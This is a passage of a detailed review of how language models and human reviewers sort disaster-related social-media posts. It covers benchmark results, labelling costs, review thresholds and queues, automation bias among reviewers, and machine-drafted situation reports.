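GPT-4o on its own, with no labels, scored 0.641, higher than a small model trained on 50 labels per category (364 to 500 per disaster). Training on all the labels, about 1,500 to 6,600 per disaster, gave 0.678.

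The LLM saves the time it takes to find volunteers and get them started. It doesn't save much labour, because 500 labels take less than four person-hours even with three people labelling each tweet.

Cost limits how many posts an LLM can classify. The researchers paid $17.83 to classify 6,463 tweets with GPT-4o. At that price, classifying every tweet at Hurricane Sandy's peak of 16,000 a minute would cost about $44 a minute. They suggest having GPT-4o label a few thousand tweets and training a small model on those labels to sort the rest, which would cost about $36 per disaster.

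Performance also depends on the disaster. In the tests by Imran and colleagues, the GPT models scored up to 0.76 on earthquakes but never above 0.70 on floods. The lower flood scores may reflect an uneven spread of tweets across categories rather than more confusing writing. In the HumAID tweets about the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, more than half fall into one category, rescue and donations. The other categories have few tweets, and a handful of mistakes in a rare category sharply lowers macro-F1. Imran and colleagues also list typing errors as a weakness of LLMs, but in their results for GPT-4o and Mistral, typos had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

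There is little evidence on how performance varies by language. All six models did better on disasters in English-speaking countries than on those elsewhere, even though HumAID contains only English tweets. On CrisisBench, the best F1 for sorting by type fell from 0.87 to 0.79 when Alam and colleagues included tweets in other languages. They added categories at the same time, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

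### Small models and fine-tuning

A field team may lack the reliable internet connection needed to use a large commercial model. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models that fit on a laptop's graphics card. Each model got the same instructions as HumAID's human annotators. The best, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored an F1 of 0.89 on posts about injured or dead people, but only 0.39 on posts about requests or urgent needs.

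The small models mostly flagged far too many posts as requests. Gemma 2, the smallest, had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.09. For every 100 real requests, it would flag 82, along with more than 800 posts that were not requests. A team with plenty of reviewers could check that many posts, but two volunteers could not.

Fine-tuning improves a small model by training it further on labelled examples. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, did this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. The parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W directly, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

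W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2% as many as W. Han and colleagues could therefore train the model on a single graphics card.

Fine-tuning on 53,531 labelled tweets raised accuracy on the ten humanitarian categories from 41.83% to 79.62%. Han and colleagues used HumAID's standard split, which puts tweets from each disaster in both the training and the test data. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would be right 80% of the time on a new disaster, though it does support pooling labels from past ones.

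Han and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a program looks up labelled tweets similar to the new one and adds them to the instructions. For the model without fine-tuning, one version of retrieval raised accuracy to 64% and another lowered it to 37%. For the fine-tuned model, every version reduced accuracy, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Their explanation is that the retrieved tweets often shared a topic with the new tweet but belonged in another category. A report of collapsed houses and a report of deaths in the same earthquake, for example, use many of the same words.

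The fine-tuned model's average confidence was 0.97 when it was wrong and 0.99 when it was right, so a reviewer could not easily use those scores to find its mistakes. The word-count classifier that Jiang and Radenkovic built was more helpful. When the tweets were divided into fifths by how far its first choice was ahead of its second, it was right on 99% of the fifth with the largest gap and 50% of the fifth with the smallest.

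### A post that fits two categories

Some of the remaining errors occur because a post can fit more than one category. Han and colleagues give this example from HumAID: "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help." The annotators labelled it "requests or urgent needs", which fits the first sentence. Both the fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4 chose "rescue, volunteering or donation effort", which fits the second.

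HumAID allows one label per tweet, so this answer counts against the model twice. It lowers recall for requests, because the model missed one, and precision for rescue, because the model added a tweet that the annotators had put under requests. Yet a person could defend either label. A logistics officer deciding where to send water would want the tweet under requests, since the Red Cross has not arrived, while an officer tracking which organisations are working where would want it under rescue.

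The same confusion is common across the dataset. In the tests by Imran and colleagues, GPT-4o put 24% of the requests under rescue. An operator can reduce this confusion with a rule, such as "if a post mentions both a need and help on the way, file it under needs". But someone has to choose the rule, and the right one depends on which mistake would do more harm.

Another solution is to allow several labels per post, as *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) does with a zero-shot LLM. This would also help with posts that report several things at once. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) cites a tweet about wildfires near Athens that reports 211 destroyed houses and at least 80 deaths. The tweet's only HumAID label is infrastructure damage, so a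 search for reports of deaths would miss it.

Han and colleagues argue that unclear categories now limit accuracy more than weak models do. They gave GPT-4 a sample of 300 tweets that their fine-tuned model had got wrong, and GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 22%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had picked tweets where one good model already disagreed with the annotators, so the sample was bound to contain many hard cases and bad labels. In one of their examples, someone writes after an earthquake that there is no water or electricity. The human label is "not humanitarian" and GPT-4's answer is infrastructure damage, which seems right. Asking new annotators to label the same tweets would show more directly how much of the disagreement comes from the categories.

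If Han and colleagues are even partly right, fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise needs and damage, but also to judge borderline cases as HumAID's annotators did. The part of the gain that comes from matching those annotators would not carry over to an agency with different priorities.

### Testing on a disaster the model has not seen

To estimate how well a classifier will work on the next disaster, researchers need to keep every tweet from some disasters out of the training data. Seeberger and colleagues did this by splitting the disasters by date in their experiments on hiding names and hashtags. They also compared BERT with small LLMs that received the annotation guidelines and one example per category. The table lists their HumAID results alongside those of other studies.

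| Model and study | Labels used from the test disasters | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (Han and colleagues) | Yes | 0.78 |
| BERT, trained on earlier disasters (Seeberger and colleagues) | No | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructions and examples (Seeberger and colleagues) | No | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, instructions and examples (Seeberger and colleagues) | No | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot (Han and colleagues) | No | 0.34 |
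| GPT-4o, zero-shot, nine categories (Imran and colleagues) | No | 0.76 |

The drop from 0.78 to 0.69 only roughly measures how much worse a classifier performs without labels from the disaster it is sorting, because the two scores come from different models and test tweets. On disasters that were new to both, BERT trained on pooled labels clearly beat the small LLMs, and it ran hundreds of times faster than the larger ones.

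A large model might do better still on a new disaster with no labels, but GPT-4o's 0.76 may overstate how well it would do. Unlike BERT, GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the tweets, news reports about the same disasters, or even the labels. The tweets date from 2016 to 2019, and the labels have been public since 2021, before OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot easily check whether its training data included any of this material. The same problem affects every zero-shot result on HumAID and CrisisBench.

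A fair test would use a disaster that began after the model's training data ends. The researchers would finalise the model's instructions before looking at the posts, remove duplicates, and have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. They would then report precision and recall for each category, since a good average can hide a poor score on requests for help.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* reports that GPT-5.1, the newest large commercial model in any of them, did worse than GPT-4o, but it gives no score. Newer models could still be better at the task, because when labels are ambiguous or wrong, a model that reads tweets more accurately can disagree with the annotators and lose points. Current models may well sort posts from a new disaster better than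 any of these scores suggests, but an operator can't confirm that from a benchmark of old tweets.

### What people still supply

Operators still have to define the categories by deciding which kinds of post matter to their agency and where borderline posts should go. They probably don't need to spend long polishing the wording of the instructions. In that study, three sets of instructions, from bare definitions to detailed descriptions, gave almost the same macro-F1, between 0.601 and 0.613.

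Large language models also need people who know the area, because a post in the right category may still be of little use. Molek and colleagues took 1,651 tweets that annotators had labelled as requests and used GPT-4o to check each for six details: the location, the type of incident, any hazards, how to reach the place, what people needed and how many needed it. In a trial, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 356 of 360 answers. Of the tweets, 63% contained at most one of these details. Only 18 tweets contained four, and none contained more.

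The invented post about the grandmother, which never names its street, has the same problem. Even when a post names places, the disaster may not have affected all of them. Hameed and colleagues cite a tweet about a damaged canal bank in Pakistan that names five places, only two of which the earthquake had affected. Their fine-tuned LLM identified affected places with an F1 of 0.74, so a person who knows the district would still have many errors to correct.

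People still have to label a sample from the new disaster to measure how well the system is doing. Labelling 100 of the posts that the system has flagged as requests takes about 15 minutes. If 70 of them are requests, precision is probably between 0.6 and 0.8.

Recall takes much longer to measure, because the missed requests are among the posts that the system did not flag, so people have to label a random sample of everything it collected. In the training data for the ten HumAID disasters above, about 3.6% of tweets are requests, so a sample of 500 would contain about 18. If the system had found 14 of them, its recall in the sample would be 0.78, but the true figure could easily be between 0.55 and 0.9. A sample with 100 requests would narrow that range considerably, but people would have to label about 2,800 posts, which would take one person seven hours. That is more labels than most teams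 would need to start using an LLM, and several times the 500 or so that GPT-4o replaced.

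## How much can human review catch, and at what delay?

An operator can use a labelled sample to estimate how many urgent posts the system misses. To find those posts and correct other mistakes, people have to review individual outputs, and a small team can read only some of them during a surge. If the system sends reviewers the posts with the lowest confidence scores, they can in principle correct more than half of its mistakes by reading a fifth of the posts. They correct fewer in practice because posts wait in a queue and reviewers overlook mistakes or accept the system's answer.

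### Choosing which posts people see

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a rule with two thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives each post a probability p of being urgent. The operator sets a lower threshold L and an upper threshold U, and the system then does one of three things:

- if p is below L, it rejects the post
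- if p is at least L but below U, it sends the post to a reviewer
- if p is U or higher, it accepts the post as urgent

The scores also let the operator predict the results, provided that they are calibrated, which means that about 90% of the posts with a score of 0.9 really are urgent:

- expected missed urgent posts = the sum of p over all rejected posts
- expected false alarms = the sum of (1 − p) over all accepted posts
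- review load = the number of posts between L and U

For example, 1,000 rejected posts with a score of 0.01 each would include about 10 urgent ones. If the team can review at most B posts, the operator tries many pairs of thresholds, discards any pair that would send more than B posts to review, and keeps the pair with the best predicted result.

The operator still has to decide what "best" means. Muric and Minton state the goal as finding as many true positives as possible within the budget. A system could meet that goal without any review by accepting every post, since it would then find all the urgent ones. Their main comparisons avoid this problem by using F1, which also penalises false positives.

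The best position for the review band depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed post and a false alarm are equally bad, reviewing a post that has probability p of being urgent prevents an expected loss of min(p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. In an emergency, missing a call for help is usually much worse. If it is c times as bad as a false alarm, review prevents an expected loss of min(cp, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/(1 + c). With c = 20, that is about 0.05, so reviewing a post with a 5% chance of being urgent prevents more expected loss than reviewing one with a 50% chance, which the system can simply flag as urgent. Muric and Minton mention weighting mistakes in this way but leave it to later work.

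They tested the rule by simulating 10,000 items, most with scores near 0 or 1. When people reviewed 20% of the items, the best pair of thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93. Further review helped less and less. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly. They also applied the method to their company's record-matching software, where they predicted an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of cases under review. They had no correct answers to check this against, so the prediction depends on the scores being calibrated.

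Real disaster posts show the same pattern. The table uses Jiang and Radenkovic's results for each fifth of their test tweets. It shows what accuracy would be if reviewers started with the tweets the classifier was least certain about and corrected every mistake they saw.

| Share of tweets reviewed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| One fifth | 93% |
| Two fifths | 97% |
| Three fifths | 99% |

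The first fifth contains 58% of all the mistakes, and the second another 27%. The classifier's certainty may be a worse guide in a disaster that was not in its training data. Jiang and Radenkovic say a team would have to validate any threshold separately before using it.

Useful confidence scores are harder to get from a large language model (LLM). The fine-tuned model that Han and colleagues tested gave almost as high a score when it was wrong as when it was right. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) summarises earlier research that found the confidence LLMs state in words is generally too high. If a model gives nearly every post a confidence score of 95%, hardly any posts fall between the thresholds, so few go to reviewers and the mistakes go through.

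One alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran their model 50 times on each item and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. This would be expensive for a stream of posts. At the price researchers paid to classify tweets with GPT-4o, running it 50 times on each post would cost about $830 an hour for 6,000 posts an hour.

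Jain and colleagues also tested this kind of division with real reviewers, who checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. The model alone was right on 87.7% of them. People alone were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when several voted on each sentence. When people decided only the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

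This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than perfect reviewers would have made. The model was right on 60.5% of those 280 sentences and the reviewers on 71.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct sentences. With five or six ratings per sentence, at about 25 ratings an hour, the review took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct sentence.

### Where people do better than the machine

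The two-threshold rule considers only how unsure the machine is, but a post that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for a person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, therefore compare the two. They write g(x) for the machine's error on case x, and f(x, k) for the error people make when they spend k units of effort on it. The planner divides the cases into a set S for the machine and a set T for people so as to minimise

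sum of g(x) over S + sum of f(x, k) over T

while keeping the total effort within a budget. People's time should go to the cases where it reduces error the most, which are not always those where the machine is least certain.

Raghu and colleagues tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so leaving those to it would free time for several doctors to look at each of the harder ones.

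Reviewers' error rates on disaster posts depend a lot on who the reviewers are. A volunteer on another continent may do no better than the software at working out which street the invented post about the grandmother means, while a neighbour may recognise the account at once. Sending the post to the first available volunteer could use up review time without improving the answer. A team could instead have distant volunteers check categories and save local ones for posts with an unclear location. Raghu and colleagues did not test their method on posts. A team would need records of past reviews to estimate where each group makes mistakes.

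### A queue in an invented flood

Neither method allows for the time a post spends waiting. The following example uses invented numbers. During a flood, 6,000 posts arrive every hour, 300 of them urgent, and the system divides them like this:

| What the system does | Posts per hour | Urgent posts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 180 | 165 |
| Sends to review | 1,020 | 120 |
| Rejects | 4,800 | 15 |

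Without any review, the team would find 165 of the 300 urgent posts, a recall of 0.55. Perfect reviewers with unlimited time would raise that to 285, or 0.95.

The team's ten reviewers spend 90 seconds on each post, so they clear 400 posts an hour while 1,020 arrive. The queue grows by 620 posts an hour and reaches 1,860 after three hours. If reviewers take posts in order of arrival, a post that arrives then waits about 4.7 hours (1,860/400). Each further hour of the surge adds about an hour and a half to the wait. If the post about the grandmother arrives three hours into the flood, a reviewer opens it more than seven and a half hours after the flood began.

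The team would need 26 reviewers to keep up. The operator could instead narrow the review band. If raising the lower threshold left 400 posts an hour for review, 84 of them urgent, the queue would disappear, but the system would reject the other 620 posts an hour, including 36 urgent ones. The next table compares the two bands for a three-hour surge that brings 900 urgent posts, and also shows the results if reviewers miss 20% of the urgent posts they read. The last column assumes that no more posts need review after the surge, so the team can clear the queue.

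| Review band and reviewers | Urgent posts found within three hours | Urgent posts found in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, reviewers miss none | 636 (71%) | 855 (95%) |
| Wide, reviewers miss 20% | 608 (68%) | 783 (87%) |
| Narrow, reviewers miss none | 747 (83%) | 747 (83%) |
| Narrow, reviewers miss 20% | 697 (77%) | 697 (77%) |

During the surge, perfect reviewers find 111 more urgent posts with the narrow band than with the wide band, but they find 108 fewer in the end. The narrow band is better for people trapped by rising water, who may need help within the hour, while the wide band is better for requests for supplies such as blankets, which are still useful the next day.

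The operator can get most of both benefits by holding the 620 lower-scoring posts instead of rejecting them. Reviewers read the higher-scoring posts first and the others when the surge ends. In the example, perfect reviewers would then find 747 urgent posts within three hours and 855 in total. But the lowest-scoring posts wait longest, and these are likely to include unusual ones like the grandmother's, which has no mention of a flood or request for help.

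*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models human review mathematically for platforms that remove harmful posts. Earlier models assigned a fixed penalty to each item sent to a person and assumed an immediate answer. In this model, the delay depends on which posts the system admits to the queue and the order in which people review them. The algorithm balances the harm from delay against the harm from mistakes on posts nobody reviews. It also accounts for errors that arise because the classifier learns only from reviewed posts. A disaster team could use the same reasoning without the mathematics by asking whether reviewing a post is worth delaying the posts behind it.

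Review speed depends on what reviewers have to do. In the example they take 90 seconds per post because they also look for a location and check whether the report is plausible. Fact-checkers for Jain and colleagues were slower still, at 13 to 25 sentences an hour. But a person can label about 400 tweets an hour if they only pick a category. At that speed, three of the ten reviewers could go through all 1,020 posts and pass on the 120 or so urgent ones. The other seven could handle 280 urgent posts an hour at the slower pace, so no queue would form. Splitting the work this way is probably the cheapest improvement available, although people who read that fast may overlook more.

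Reviewers who miss 20% of the urgent posts in the wide band miss 24 from each hour's posts, more than the 15 that the system rejects. A second reviewer who also missed 20%, independently of the first, would reduce the share missed to 4%, but the team would spend twice as long on every post.

Human review is also a poor way to catch urgent posts that the system rejects with high confidence. Only one in 320 of the rejected posts is urgent, so a reviewer reading 40 posts an hour would find one about every eight hours. Reviewing a random sample of rejected posts is useful for estimating recall, but it would lead to very few rescues.

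### How labellers lose track of a rare category

Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues tested how far that holds for disaster tweets in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*. They distinguish mistakes, which happen when a labeller hasn't yet learned what a category covers, from slips, which happen when she knows the categories but applies the wrong one, perhaps because she has just seen ten damage reports in a row and "damage" comes to mind first. More training should reduce mistakes but would do little about slips.

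The researchers attribute many slips to memory. Psychologists have long found that recall fades roughly exponentially after learning, and Pandey and colleagues assume that a labeller's grasp of a category fades in the same way when she stops seeing examples of it. They model the chance of an error as

γ / (1 + e^(λ − αt))

where t is the time since she last saw a post in that category, and γ, λ and α set how high the risk can go, where it starts and how fast it rises. With the values they estimated from their own data, and t counted in posts, the chance of error is 22% immediately after an example, 37% after 20 posts and 59% after 50. It levels off at 75%, which is what guessing among four categories would give.

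Three graduate students took part in a small initial laboratory study of this effect. All had worked with social-media data for at least six months. Each separately labelled a stream of 800 tweets from Hurricane Harvey as damage, rescue and donations, affected people, or not relevant. The students were most likely to agree on the right label when the category had just appeared, and after the longest gaps between appearances, none of them chose the right one.

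However, most gaps were shorter than ten tweets, so the result for long gaps depends on few examples. The students also made many errors on categories they had just seen, which memory can't explain. Two of them agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the third reached only 0.48 and 0.46 with the others. Differences between labellers may matter more to an operator than the gaps.

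A second experiment used paid online workers, who each labelled about 20 tweets in a fixed order. Three of the tweets were about affected people. Two came near the start with one tweet between them, and the third came after about fifteen tweets from other categories. The researchers rotated the three tweets among these positions so that a difficult tweet could not distort the result. In the 44 responses they kept, the error rate was 0.32 at the first position, 0.18 at the second and 0.48 at the third. The difference between the third position and the average of the first two was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

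The long gap came at the end of the task, so workers may have been tired or bored by then. In a parallel test with even gaps, the error rate was only 0.18 for the third tweet, which also came late. That makes fatigue a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the two groups saw different sequences. The parallel test was meant to show that people make fewer mistakes as they learn a category. Its error rates were 0.13, 0.25 and 0.18, which show no improvement, and with 38 responses the result was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

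If the memory effect is real, it matters most for the posts responders most need to find. Requests for help make up under 4% of the tweets in the HumAID disasters described earlier, so a reviewer may read dozens of posts between one request and the next. The risk would be greatest when she searches the rejected posts, where hundreds of irrelevant posts separate the urgent ones.

To reduce slips, Pandey and colleagues changed which posts labellers see and when. Their method builds on active learning but temporarily holds back posts that seem to belong to the category with the highest product of two scores. The first score measures how much labels in a category have made the classifier worse at the others. The second, e^(−ΔT), is high when the category has appeared twice within a short time ΔT. While one category is held back, the labeller sees the rarer ones more often.

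The researchers tested the new method in simulations on tweets from three hurricanes, using a simulated labeller that made errors according to the memory formula. Classifiers trained with the method reached a higher AUC than those trained on random posts or on uncertain posts alone. When the simulated labeller never forgot, all the methods did about equally well. The new method also had no advantage over ordinary active learning in the first three batches of posts, when a team would most need a good classifier.

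The simulation shows that the method works if people forget as the formula predicts, but no human labeller used it in these experiments. It is also unsuitable for review, because a reviewer can't leave calls for help unread when too many arrive, whereas a classifier that learns slightly less about damage for an hour does little harm. The researchers also suggest reminders with examples of each category and limits on how many posts or categories a person handles at a time, which would suit reviewers better. They didn't test either measure, or the effects of stress and workload. A team could try the reminders by inserting a known example of a rare category every 20 posts or so, and could also use these to measure how often each reviewer misses one.

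### Seeing the machine's answer first

The reviewers discussed so far judged each post for themselves, but most review screens show the machine's label and ask the reviewer to confirm or change it. This makes two errors more likely. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The other is anchoring, where a reviewer thinks about the case but still ends up closer to the machine's answer than she would have without seeing it.

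Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions affect the way people label text, using 410 paid workers. The main task was to mark the themes in 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When workers did not see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

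The workers who agreed with GPT-4 were not necessarily wrong, because the themes were open to interpretation, but their labels could no longer serve as an independent test of the model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A disaster team that estimates precision by asking reviewers to confirm the system's labels will therefore probably get too high a figure, and adding reviewers won't help if they all see the same suggestion.

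Wrong advice makes people less accurate when there is a right answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave advice on three cases, and in one it contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. Few people accepted the wrong advice outright, but many chose a "medium" probability of guilt, as though compromising between the statements and the advice.

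Correct advice, by contrast, improved people's judgments. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its advice first got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. Whether a suggestion helps or harms overall therefore depends on how often it is right. This is a reason for particular caution in the middle band, which by design contains the posts the machine most often gets wrong.

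The experiment closest to emergency work used summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental-health crisis. People who received no advice treated men of different races and religions alike. Some of the others received recommendations from a model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Despite their clinical training, the clinicians in this group had 54% higher odds of calling the police for Black men than for white men, and 49% higher odds for men described as Muslim. For the non-clinicians, the odds were 55% and 72% higher.

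Reviewers also find some machine errors much harder to spot than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% when spotting the error meant applying one of the written rules. Everyone saw an AI suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many errors people would have made without one. Reviewers of disaster posts may have the same difficulty, because many mistakes in that work involve applying a rule. They would easily notice a post about a football match marked as urgent, but are less likely to question a post filed under rescue when the agency's rule says to file it under needs.

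People can miss even the worst errors when they monitor a machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants monitored a machine's estimates of how well other people had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and their adjustments to the worst estimates were smaller.

Most of this evidence comes from paid online workers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, and the few studies that did find bias under such conditions found much weaker signs of it. An experienced duty officer may therefore resist bad advice better than these experiments suggest. Digital volunteers care about the outcome,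 but many are neither emergency experts nor familiar with the area. *The humanitarian AI paradox* cites earlier research in warning that time pressure, uncertainty and a lack of specialist knowledge may all increase automation bias. A disaster can easily combine all three, though the paper doesn't test them together.

Experienced staff can also make the opposite error and ignore a machine that is right. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial on 5,242 emergency calls, in which software listened and could alert the dispatcher when it suspected a cardiac arrest. The software recognised significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who didn't. This is the only one of these experiments on real emergencies, and its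 result suggests that reviewers will not always defer to the machine.

### Changing what reviewers see

The simplest remedy is to hide the machine's label until the reviewer has given her own. This helped in the study by Agudo and colleagues, but the benefit faded once people saw the wrong advice and could change their minds. After that, only 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, against 34.2% of those who saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. A disaster team should therefore save the reviewer's first answer. If it differs from the machine's label, a second person who has seen neither can decide, rather than the first reviewer reconsidering her answer.

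Another approach is to show evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on the sentences where their model was least confident. Only one significantly improved accuracy. It showed people search results and quotations from web pages, but not the model's reasoning or conclusion. This raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the model was right, and did not lower it where the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more where the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. With several people voting on each sentence, the evidence display raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

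That benefit also disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of reviewers had become more skilled and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with the model's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A review screen that helps new volunteers on the first day may therefore reduce their accuracy by the end of a long deployment. For a disaster post, the equivalent evidence display would show the original text, earlier posts from the same account and a map, with no suggested category.

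The wording of advice also affects how people respond to it. In the hotline experiment, Adam and colleagues showed some participants a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence, instead of a recommendation to call the police. Biased flags led to no significant racial or religious differences in people's decisions, but flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased. Clinicians still took some notice of the flags, while people without medical training seem to have mostly ignored them. If volunteers respond in the same way, flags would protect them from bad advice mainly because they would find it easier to disregard any advice, good or bad.

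Warnings about AI error have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people sorted items with help from a biased AI. Telling them the AI's error rate, or simply that it could be wrong, reduced their errors in the first two. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions, although they copied the AI's bias less when they later worked alone.

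When Beck and colleagues made people type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, people rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect ones, so accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Attitudes mattered more, since people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it. A team can make rejecting a label as quick as accepting one, but it can't easily choose its volunteers by attitude during a flood.

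Some of these remedies also take time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling short texts for emotion took about 50% longer working without an LLM's labels than checking them. Schroeder and colleagues found no such saving, as their workers took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though some of that time was spent on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. If the 50% figure applied to the ten reviewers in the invented flood, hiding the labels would cut their output from 400 posts an hour to about 267. The queue for even the narrow band would then grow by about 133 posts an hour.

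A team that can't accept this delay could hide the label on only a random tenth of the posts it reviews. Comparing those answers with the ones reviewers give when they can see the label would show how much the label influences them. If the difference is small, the team can keep using the faster screen that shows the label.

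## Can a machine-written situation report stand without a human author?

Reviewing every post still produces only a sorted list, while the people coordinating a response need a dated, attributed situation report. An LLM can draft one quickly, and in one detailed comparison the best machine drafts covered about as many of the expected topics as professional reports did. But for the three disasters with the most evidence, the drafts contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day, mainly because the posts didn't include those figures. A person still has to find the figures, date them, trace their sources and issue the report on an agency's behalf.

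### From posts to a draft

A typical system selects posts, groups them and then has an LLM write the text. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes one that keeps only the posts relevant to the affected area. Versions of BERT then label each post by type of content, emotion, kind of damage and place. The system groups posts about the same incident, such as a collapsed building, and passes a selection to GPT-4 with instructions to write for a particular reader. Firefighters might get details of water sources and access routes, while ambulance crews get a short list of incidents in one area. The system can also add outside information such as emergency phone numbers.

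Reports written this way scored higher than those ChatGPT wrote from unsorted posts, on measures such as coherence and in assessments by field experts. But coherence is a weak test of a situation report, because a coherent paragraph can still give the wrong death toll.

Some systems copy sentences from the posts (extractive summarisation), while others write new ones (abstractive summarisation). An extractive system would print the invented post from the flood unchanged: "water rising on our street, grandmother upstairs". An abstractive system might write "An elderly resident is trapped on an upper floor." That is easier to read, but the person who wrote the post didn't say she was trapped. If the system merged the post with a similar one from another street, it might write "Several elderly residents are trapped", and a reader could no longer tell how many families had asked for help.

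Citations let a reader trace a sentence in a machine-written report back to its source. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, built a system that adds them automatically. It works from agency reports and news articles instead of social-media posts, and the researchers tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 emergencies. The system cuts the documents into four-sentence passages and groups passages on similar subjects. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and a second model removes any that are vague, political, about the distant past or about another country. The system then finds the passages relevant to each question, and an LLM answers the question and cites them. No person takes part between loading the documents and producing the report.

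Citation precision and recall were both a little over 76%. In work of this kind, precision usually means the share of citations that support the sentence they follow, and recall means the share of sentences that their citations fully support. By those definitions, nearly one sentence in four lacked full support. An editor would have to check every sentence against its citations, because faulty citations look the same as good ones.

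A citation to a post is also weaker evidence than a citation to an agency report. It proves only that someone posted the claim, and forty cited posts may all come from one person's message that neighbours copied.

### Scoring summaries against lists of facts

The main public tests of disaster summaries came from CrisisFACTS, a competition that ran in 2022 and 2023 as part of an annual evaluation sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams received news articles and posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, and their systems produced a list of important developments for each day of a disaster. The lists were meant for emergency managers filling in form ICS 209, which US responders use to report the status of an incident.

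McCreadie and Buntain (2023) describe in *CrisisFACTS* how the first competition scored these lists. Assessors read the Wikipedia page for each disaster, the news articles it linked to and the tweets that earlier work had marked as high priority. From these they wrote down every fact that might belong on the form, up to 404 for one disaster. They then matched the systems' output to the facts by hand. The best systems' daily summaries covered about 20% of the facts.

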